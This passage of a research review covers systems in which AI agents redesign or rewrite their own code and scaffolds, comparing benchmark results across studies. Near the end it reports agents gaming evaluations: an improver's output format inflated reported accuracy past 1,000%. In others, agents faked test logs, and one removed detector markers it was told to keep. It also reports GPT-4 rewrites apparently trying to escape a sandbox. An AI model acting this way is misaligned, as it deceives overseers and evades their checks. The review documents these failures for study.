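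Some of the designs also worked on other tasks and with another model. Agents from the MGSM search solved 65% to 70% of the problems in GSM8K, another set of school mathematics questions, compared with 44% for the best hand-made agent. They also beat the hand-made agents in reading comprehension, but not in science. On ARC, Hu and colleagues moved three discovered agents from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One scored 48.3% and the other two scored 38.7% and 39.7%, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-made agent. The change of model mattered more than the search, since the score for simple step-by-step reasoning rose from 6.0% with GPT-3.5 to 25.3% with Sonnet without any redesign.

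### Does the archive help?

The archive is supposed to let later designs build on earlier ones. If it works, even a fixed meta agent can make cumulative progress, because it has more to learn from in each round. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* by changing what an ADAS-style meta agent could see. One version saw every earlier design, as in the original system. Another saw only the seven hand-made agents, so each new design was an independent attempt. The third saw the seven best designs so far. The test scores are averages over three runs.

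| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | All earlier designs | Hand-made agents only | Seven best designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent did worse when it was shown all of its earlier designs than when it was shown none. Showing it only the best ones removed this disadvantage, but on average did no better than independent attempts. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore seems to come from generating many designs and keeping the best one, with little sign that the designs build on each other. Three runs are too few to settle small differences, though the gap on MGSM is about ten points.

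ADAS also did poorly with a newer base model. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-5 mini on 13 sets of tasks, where its agents averaged 55.6. A hand-made agent with step-by-step reasoning averaged 59.3 and scored higher on 11 of the 13. Hao and colleagues were testing ADAS as a rival to their own system, so they may not have got the best out of it. But the result fits what Hu and colleagues found when they changed models on ARC. The agent with the most complex feedback was best for GPT-3.5, while a simpler one was best for the stronger models. A workflow that compensates for one model's weaknesses may hinder the next model.

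### Learning from records of past attempts

A score shows whether a scaffold worked but not why. Newer systems also give the meta agent a record of what happened during each attempt.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, as the meta agent. Every scaffold it tried got a folder containing the code, the scores and the full record of prompts, tool calls and outputs. The records were far too long for a single prompt, so the meta agent searched the folders with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

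In one search on a coding benchmark, the first candidates combined repairs to the scaffold's structure with a rewritten prompt, and they scored worse than before. The meta agent identified the prompt change as the likely cause because the failed candidates shared it, and tested the repairs without it. It later tried a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, which became the run's best candidate. The meta agent would have had much less evidence to guide these choices if it had seen only the scores.

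Lee and colleagues measured how much the records helped on a text classification task, with GPT-OSS-120B as the base model. They gave Meta-Harness and the competing search methods the same meta agent model and number of scaffold evaluations. The table gives accuracy on the tasks used for the search.

| Search method | Median scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent designs, keeping the best | 34.0 | 44.2 |
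| OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover, a search that reuses promising designs | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Meta-Harness with code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness with code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness with full records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Without the records, Meta-Harness did no better than independent attempts, which agrees with what El and colleagues found for ADAS. With the records, its median scaffold beat the best scaffold from any other method. Past attempts can therefore help a fixed meta agent a great deal if it can examine them in detail. The comparison gave each method the same number of evaluations, but a meta agent that reads full records also processes more text.

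ReCreate, Hao and colleagues' system, also uses records. Claude Opus 4.5 examines the attempts of a task agent running on GPT-5 mini, along with the test results and the files the agent left behind. It drafts a change to the scaffold for each task, then combines the drafts into changes that should help with the whole type of task. The second step is meant to filter out fixes that work for only one case. In software repair, for example, the records showed that agents often committed their changes too early and so submitted an empty patch. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points.

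ReCreate needed only about 20 tasks for each search and averaged 66.2 on the 13 test sets, compared with 60.1 for the best hand-made agent. When Hao and colleagues removed one type of evidence at a time, removing the step-by-step records hurt performance most. Designing a scaffold cost 36% to 82% less than with ADAS, because ReCreate doesn't have to evaluate a long series of candidates to find out which changes help.

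### A model that repairs its own scaffold

ReCreate relies on a strong model to design scaffolds for a weaker one. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had the same frozen model do the tasks and propose changes to the scaffold. They tried this with MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5.

Each round has three stages. The agent first attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. Two timeouts go into different groups if one came from repeating a failed command and the other from endless exploration, because they need different repairs. The model then proposes several small edits to the scaffold, each aimed at one kind of failure. Finally, the system reruns the tasks with each edit as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. It does this on two sets of tasks, and the model sees failures only from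 the first set. If P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of successes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit when

ΔP₁ ≥ 0, ΔP₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

It merges the accepted edits, and the new scaffold is the starting point for the next round.

Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated apps. The success rates below are for the second set of tasks, which they call held-out.

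| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The success rate rose in all nine cases, but some of the samples are small. The Terminal-Bench percentages come from 21 tasks with two attempts each, so the three gains are 9, 6 and 6 additional successes out of 42. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one additional success out of 66. These tasks were also used to help choose which edits to keep, so they are not strictly held out, and edits that did well on them by chance were more likely to be kept.

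The edits are modest. MiniMax M2.5 ended up with three on Terminal-Bench. One is an instruction to create a first version of the required output file early, and another corrects the format for image references. The third interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to summarise its evidence and choose a small next step.

### Weak starting scaffolds

Self-Harness starts with a scaffold that has a short general prompt, basic tools for files and shell commands, and no helper agents. Its mechanism for interrupting unproductive loops is switched off. On AppWorld, GLM-5's overall success rate rose from 44.4% to 85.0% after the search added two rules: read every page of a list before changing anything, and return a text answer only if the task asks for information. An engineer who looked through a few failed attempts would probably have added both. Zhang and colleagues compare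 their final scaffolds with the initial ones, not with good hand-made ones, so their results show that models can repair obvious omissions but not that they can match an engineer.

Meta-Harness shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Lee and colleagues started the Terminal-Bench 2 search from two hand-made scaffolds, Terminus 2 and the stronger Terminus-KIRA.

| Scaffold | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Claude Haiku 4.5 |
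|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

With Opus 4.6, the gain is 13.5 percentage points over Terminus 2 but only 1.7 over Terminus-KIRA, or about 1.5 of the 89 tasks. Even that gain may be overstated, because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation. Another hand-made scaffold, ForgeCode, has a reported score of 81.8%, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code. With the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, the gain over Terminus-KIRA was larger, and the new scaffold also beat the best reported hand-made one, which scored 35.5%.

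The same thing happened in mathematics, where Meta-Harness designed a way to retrieve solved problems that might help with a new one. Average accuracy across five models was 4.7 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, but only 1.3 points higher than with a standard keyword search.

ReCreate offers better evidence on this point because it starts from a minimal scaffold but is compared with hand-made agents. Its lead of about six points suggests that automatic design can do more than fill in what a poor scaffold lacks. However, the hand-made agents used general techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism, rather than the specialised scaffolds that engineers build to compete on one benchmark.

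Redesign can also fail to help. *BOXBOX* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to make software run faster. On the test tasks, a scaffold that a search had revised over many rounds gave a speedup of 1.28 times, while a frozen scaffold gave 1.44 times. This kind of search was a baseline for the paper's own method, so the test may not show the search at its best.

### Extra model calls

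The best ARC agent that ADAS found writes five candidate programs for each puzzle. It gets a general review of each program and separate reviews from an "efficiency expert", a "readability expert" and a "simplicity expert". It revises each program up to three times, then makes one more call to produce a final answer, for a total of up to 41 model calls. The best hand-made agent on ARC samples five answers and combines them.

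Some of the gain from 8.0% to 13.7% may therefore come from the additional attempts. The agent's code is another reason to doubt that the elaborate reviews produced the gain. One line, meant to remove repetition from the feedback, splits it into single words, deletes the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the revision step received the reviewers' advice as a jumble of words. Hu and colleagues did not give the hand-made agents the same number of calls, so the contribution of the design itself is unknown.

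El and colleagues asked instead whether the redesigned agents were worth their cost. Suppose that a hand-made agent costs c per question and answers a share p correctly, while a redesigned agent costs c′ and answers a share p′ correctly. If the search costs C₀, the redesigned agent has the lower cost per correct answer only after more than

n = C₀ / (c · p′/p − c′)

questions. If its running cost rises by a larger factor than its accuracy, it never catches up, however many questions it answers. The redesigned agents were on average more expensive to run than the hand-made ones. On DROP and MMLU, they broke even after about 15,000 questions when the meta agent made independent designs. On MGSM and GPQA they never did.

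A redesigned scaffold can improve accuracy without using more tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In text classification, the best Meta-Harness scaffold reached 48.6% accuracy on test questions, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a strong hand-made scaffold. It added 11,400 tokens of context, while ACE added 50,800, so more context cannot explain the gain. About two-thirds of the gain came from one of the three datasets, which involves predicting criminal charges. Self-Harness kept the budget the same before and after redesign, so a higher limit cannot explain its gain either, though an agent that used to give up early may now use more of its budget.

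### How much the designer matters

Hao and colleagues also varied the designer while keeping the task agent the same. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the meta agent, ReCreate consistently produced better scaffolds than people had, but with GPT-5 mini it failed to beat the hand-made scaffolds in most domains. Lee and colleagues believe that their method became practical only when coding agents improved around early 2026. So a better designer produces better scaffolds, which is one of the things a self-improvement loop needs. But in both cases the better designer came from a better base model, which AI companies produced by training, not by redesigning a scaffold.

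The result for GPT-5 mini also makes the Self-Harness gains look less impressive. In Self-Harness, too, each model designed its own scaffold, but it only had to beat a minimal one.

Hu and colleagues pointed out that a meta agent is itself an agent, so a search could improve it too, but they left this to future work. Self-Harness goes a small way toward this. The model proposes edits while running inside the current scaffold, so an edit accepted in one round could affect the proposals in the next. But Zhang and colleagues measured only task success, and did not compare how well the model designs scaffolds when running in the first scaffold and in the last.

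## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code?

A fixed meta agent is as skilled at its last redesign as at its first. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers built three influential systems in which the program redesigns itself. Their scores are now dated because the models they used are several generations old, and SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark used for two of them, has lost much of its value as a measure. The comparisons within each experiment remain more useful because they help separate the effect of self-modification from that of ordinary search.

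### A program that improves programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is the simplest of the three. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some piece of code, scores the answers and returns the best one. Their method rests on three definitions:

- A utility u is a function that scores a solution s. The solutions are programs, so u might run a program and measure its accuracy.
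- An improver I is a program that takes a utility, a solution and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′ = I(u, s, L). With a good improver, u(s′) is much higher than u(s).
- The meta-utility û scores an improver by the solutions it produces. It is the average over a set D of training tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

An improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility is a way of scoring it. The improver can therefore work on its own code just as it works on any other program:

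I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Zelikman and colleagues tested this on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule picks some of the ten positions and labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of ones there. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. The model rewrites the improver without access to the puzzle, so it cannot build the answer into the improver's code. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

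One of the improved improvers also did better than the original on five tasks that had played no part in its development.

| Task | Starting program | After the original improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string-distance puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
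| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

GPT-4's rewrites used search methods such as keeping several good solutions and expanding each one, or trying riskier changes at first and safer ones later. Some rewrites resembled scaffolds that researchers published only after the model's training data ended. But Zelikman and colleagues did not think the rewrites were better than scaffolds that experts had engineered.

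The same loop did not work with weaker models. In 25 runs with GPT-3.5, only 12% produced an improvement of at least 3%, although its original improver started at 65%, higher than GPT-4's. Many of its ideas were reasonable, but the code was too simple or wrong. One strategy randomly replaced bits of text, with a small probability for each line. This did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own longer code. Other improvers accidentally returned their input unchanged, which ended all progress. With the open model Mixtral, scores fell more slowly than with GPT-3.5, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes such as better documentation.

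Zelikman and colleagues write that "this is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same. The meta-utility also scores an improver by the puzzle-solving programs it writes rather than by the improvers it writes, and they note that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at improving itself. The results therefore show only that applying the improver to itself produced a better tool for improving ordinary programs.

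### One agent in place of two

STOP rewrites a single short function. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison applied the idea to SICA, a complete software agent that can edit all of its own Python code. In each round, the best version so far acts as the meta agent. It looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it into the code. The new version then runs on a set of benchmarks. "Best" depends on cost and speed as well as success:

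U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

An agent that reaches the five-minute limit on a problem gets half of this value. A version can therefore win by solving the same problems faster or for less money.

The starting agent already had sub-agents for coding and reasoning, as well as an overseer, a separate model process that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. But the agent could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file. The main run lasted 15 rounds, cost about $7,000 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work.

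| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best score (round) | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 17% | 53% (14) | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench, 50 programming problems | 65% | 71% (15) | 71% |
| Editing files to match a target | 82% | 96% (6) | 91% |
| Finding where code defines a name | 35% | 43% (11) | 40% |

The large gain was on SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and has to search many files and make precise edits. SICA soon wrote itself tools for changing part of a file, and later one for locating definitions in Python code. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble those of programming competitions, it gained only six points, and its score fell as low as 54% in between. Its SWE-bench score was also uneven, at 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. With 50 tasks, a typical chance error is about seven points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain swings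 of that size, and some of the rewrites probably made the agent worse.

The low starting score also makes the overall gain look larger. Robeyns and colleagues say the five-minute limit probably kept the first agent from performing as well as its model normally could, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. An agent that times out while copying out a long file can score much higher with a better editor without getting better at understanding bugs.

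A second experiment, on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), produced little improvement. The reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, which by itself scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, an average of 83%. The whole starting agent averaged only 76%. In many runs the main agent simply passed the question to the sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that could already reason. A scaffold can give a model access to files and tools that it lacks, but telling the model how to think may interfere with its reasoning.

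Robeyns and colleagues struggled to get the agent to propose ideas that were both new and feasible. Early suggestions strongly influenced later ones, so a run that started with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way to cache open files, tended to produce variations on it. They also did not run a version in which the starting agent made every edit, so we can't use the rise from 17% to 53% to tell whether SICA's improvements to itself made its later edits any better.

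### From proofs to tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine was designed to answer that question, among others. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical computer that Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The computer's software has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment, along with a utility function such as expected future reward. The machine switches to a new program when the proof searcher finds one along with a proof that switching now would bring higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The new program can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

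Before rewriting its code, the machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, since it might find an even better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is therefore globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function, and not just better than similar alternatives. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, as Gödel showed, and others have proofs that would take more time or memory than the machine has.

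Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why a language-model agent cannot produce such proofs. The effect of a new tool depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool built for one setting may confuse the agent in another. The team instead tested each change on benchmarks. Its members included Hu, Lu and Clune, who had developed ADAS. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026.

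Testing is practical, but a benchmark score measures only how well the new version solves tasks now. Schmidhuber's utility also includes all the future effects of a rewrite, including its effects on later rewrites. An edit that lowers the score but makes later edits easier could satisfy his condition, yet a search that kept only immediate gains would discard it. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by keeping versions that don't look promising yet.

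### How the archive and the tests work

The search starts with one agent and adds a new one in each iteration:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code.
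4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, and it joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A parent's chance of selection depends on its score and on how many working children it already has. For an agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and the probability of selection is this weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no working children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Every agent that hasn't reached a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

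Most new agents don't justify an expensive test, so the system tests them in stages. On SWE-bench, each agent first gets 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it still works. Agents that pass get 50 more. If an agent then solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive, it gets another 140. (All 200 tasks come from only three Python projects: Django, Sphinx and Astropy.)

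Step 2 limits how far the agent improves itself. A separate model, rather than the parent, decides what to change, using a prompt that people wrote. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 for this because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't make its own diagnosis. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises how little evidence goes into each edit, typically one agent's recent failure on a single task.

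### What 80 iterations achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench subset, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is about a third smaller, as one would expect when a search picks the best of many agents on a small sample. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) later reported gains of only about 4 to 8 points from its own method of scaffold rewriting, averaged over twelve runs on tasks kept out of the search.

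Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent.

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
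| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine" presents its transfer results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. That is true on SWE-bench, where the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was even larger than with the model used in the search. On Polyglot, the gains with other models were only slightly more than one percentage point. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent gave 32.0%, more than the search achieved with o3-mini. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

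The starting agent was deliberately weak, so that improvements would be easy to see. OpenHands, a human-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. Anthropic had reported 49% on all of SWE-bench Verified using that model and a much simpler agent, which, like the starting agent, had only a command line and a file editor. The design of Anthropic's agent was public before the Darwin Gödel Machine was. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (December 2024), a blog post, compared it with OpenHands.

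Anthropic's editor already had the exact string replacement that the search later added. The two benchmark scores come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that much of the 30-point gain made up for a poor starting scaffold. The system did better against human work on Polyglot, where its best agent clearly beat Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested against that benchmark for over a year.

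### What the agent changed and what it could not

Six edits turned the starting agent into the best one on SWE-bench:

- It rejected patches that were empty or changed only test files, and tried again.
- It could view selected lines of a file.
- It could replace an exact string without rewriting the whole file.
- It summarised earlier parts of the conversation when the text became too long for the model.
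- It produced up to three candidate patches, ran tests on them and used a model to choose the best.
- It showed each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results, and called on the model to choose only if several patches tied for the best score.

The best Polyglot agent developed similarly, with finer editing and up to three attempts informed by test results. These are sensible engineering changes, and several make more use of the same model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

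The published code also shows that people had already written some of the functions that a later edit relied on. The starting program contained functions for running regression tests and choosing between patches, but its main routine for solving tasks made a single attempt and did not use them. The edit that introduced several candidate patches called these functions. The search still had to find a way to combine them and establish that the result helped.

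The agent could not retrain its base model, alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping versions, or change how o1 diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the search procedure fixed may limit acceleration. They did so because their budget was limited and finding a better procedure could take far more compute, since testing each one would require running a search.

The benchmark was also fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that systems with a fixed evaluator can exhaust their benchmark or learn to exploit it. STOP showed early signs of exploitation. Zelikman and colleagues' accuracy calculation assumed a particular prediction format. A rewritten improver returned a different format, and the reported accuracy exceeded 1,000%. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 improvements to a program that contained a flag to keep its code in a sandbox, an isolated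 environment for running it safely. A simple check found apparent attempts to run code outside the sandbox in 0.42% of the answers, and adding a warning did not lower the rate.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem with a different score. Its agents sometimes wrote fake output from tests they had not run. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, says in its public account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that an agent could later mistake such a fake log for a real result. Zhang and colleagues ran another search that scored agents on avoiding this behaviour. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, while another reached a perfect 2 by removing the markers that the detector relied on. It had been instructed not to change the markers and could not see the detector's code. The researchers caught this by examining the record of edits.

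### Does better coding make a better self-editor?

The argument that the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement could accelerate depends on treating its coding score as a measure of how well it edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues call this link a key assumption. Sakana AI states it as a finding, writing that a higher score means the system "has also gotten better at improving itself".

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of self-editing by removing parts of the system. In one variant, the starting agent made every edit, as in ADAS, while the agents it edited kept changing. In two others, agents edited themselves but the system had less freedom to choose which version to build on.

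| Who makes the edits | Which version can become a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent itself | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent itself | Only the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent itself | Only the latest working one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the gain didn't require self-editing. With the starting agent as a fixed editor, the search gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 points on Polyglot. Self-editing was associated with the remaining 11 and 10 points. Without the archive, self-editing agents that always edited the latest working version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Always choosing the best version, as SICA does, reduced the gain by about as much as using a fixed editor did.

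The archive helps the Darwin Gödel Machine by supplying earlier agents to edit, so the search can return to an older one after a run of bad changes. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. In ADAS, the meta agent reads the archive instead, and a long list of old designs can distract it. That may be why El and colleagues found that an ADAS-style meta agent did worse when it saw all its earlier designs.

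A more direct sign of editing skill is how often an edit leaves the new agent able to work on code. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still work on code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This fits the assumption, since an agent that can replace one line is less likely to break a file than one that must rewrite the whole file. But the figure was also 32.5% when agents edited themselves without the archive. Self-editing does not reliably produce better editors if the search keeps building on bad versions.

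These comparisons are the best evidence from the three systems, but they leave several explanations open. The 10-point difference on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. The full system's result was fairly stable, averaging 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the variants. All of them ran for 80 iterations, but the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the fixed-editor and no-archive variants cost about $10,000 each. The variants might have narrowed the gap if they had run longer, with the full system's budget.

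Some of the better agents' advantage as editors may also come from making several attempts at each job. Because o1 chose the changes, the experiment mainly tests whether improved agents are better at carrying out a request. It provides much less evidence about whether they are better at deciding what to improve, which was the part that Robeyns and colleagues found hard. A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to which agents are worth building on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' scores with the later success of their descendants and found only a weak correlation.

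## Does an agent that rewrites itself get better at rewriting itself?

Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine did not establish whether agents with higher coding scores are better at rewriting themselves. Later work tests this more directly. Some researchers have tracked whether high-scoring agents produce good descendants. Others have had an improved agent make improvements and compared its results with another agent's, which separates skill at improving from skill at the tasks.

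### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, borrowed the biological term "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. In a search that keeps an archive, an agent's clade contains the agent itself, the versions it produced, the versions those produced, and so on. Its clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score one can expect from the best agent in that clade when the search ends:

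CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over the clade of a

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. This form assumes the search ends by picking the agent with the highest U. Even a mediocre agent has a high CMP if its descendants are likely to do well.

Wang and colleagues prove that a coding-agent search with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that repeating a test doesn't change its expected result, and that each self-modification uses one unit of the budget while proofs use none. Nobody knows the true CMP in advance, so a practical search has to estimate it.

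SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine in effect use an agent's own score to estimate how well its descendants will do. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating each agent's estimate with the score of its best descendant. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.38, respectively. Even at 0.44, agents' own scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in their best descendants' scores.

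These numbers are only indirect evidence about editing skill. Each score comes from a small number of tasks, so it is noisy, and the noise lowers the correlation. But descendants inherit their ancestor's code, which should raise the correlation, because a good agent will tend to have good descendants even if it edits badly. The numbers are still a reason not to treat a higher coding score as proof that an agent is better at editing itself.

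The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

Suppose that agent A solved 5 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 3 and 2, while agent B solved only 4 but its children solved 6 and 7. A's clade (A and its children) succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts, and B's succeeded in 17 of 30. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore be more likely to choose B to produce another child, even though A itself scored higher.

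This estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained its best descendant. But the search also adds more children to clades with high estimates, and the best of many children will usually outscore the best of a few, so this allocation may account for some of the correlation.

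The Huxley-Gödel Machine also allocates tests differently. While the Darwin Gödel Machine immediately tests every new agent on a batch of tasks, it runs one task at a time and gives more tests to agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. Wang and colleagues compared the three systems with the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests.

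| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU hours | Polyglot | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could be chance. Its saving in computing time is much larger, but Wang and colleagues attribute that to running edits and tests in parallel. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing parents by how well their descendants perform.

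In a larger search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-built system. The method finds good coding agents, and its estimates of which clades are promising get more accurate as results come in, but it calculates those estimates with a fixed, human-written formula. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents late in the search were better at rewriting themselves than agents at the start.

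### Better evidence for each edit

*Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps this way of choosing parents but changes what an agent sees when it edits itself. The system can show the agent a single failed attempt, or its attempts at two different tasks so the agent can look for a recurring weakness. It can also show how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* explains the expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that knows only this has a one in ten chance of picking the faulty part. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only three parts, the chance rises to one in three, even though the editor is no more skilled than before.

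The search raised the Polyglot score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the paper reports consistent gains over the earlier methods. A better improvement procedure can evidently produce better agents. But people designed this procedure, and the system used it unchanged throughout.

### A meta agent that can edit itself

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its own improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang also led, a separate model with a human-written prompt decided what each agent should change. A hyperagent combines the task agent and the meta agent in one program. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including the code and instructions that determine how it makes edits.

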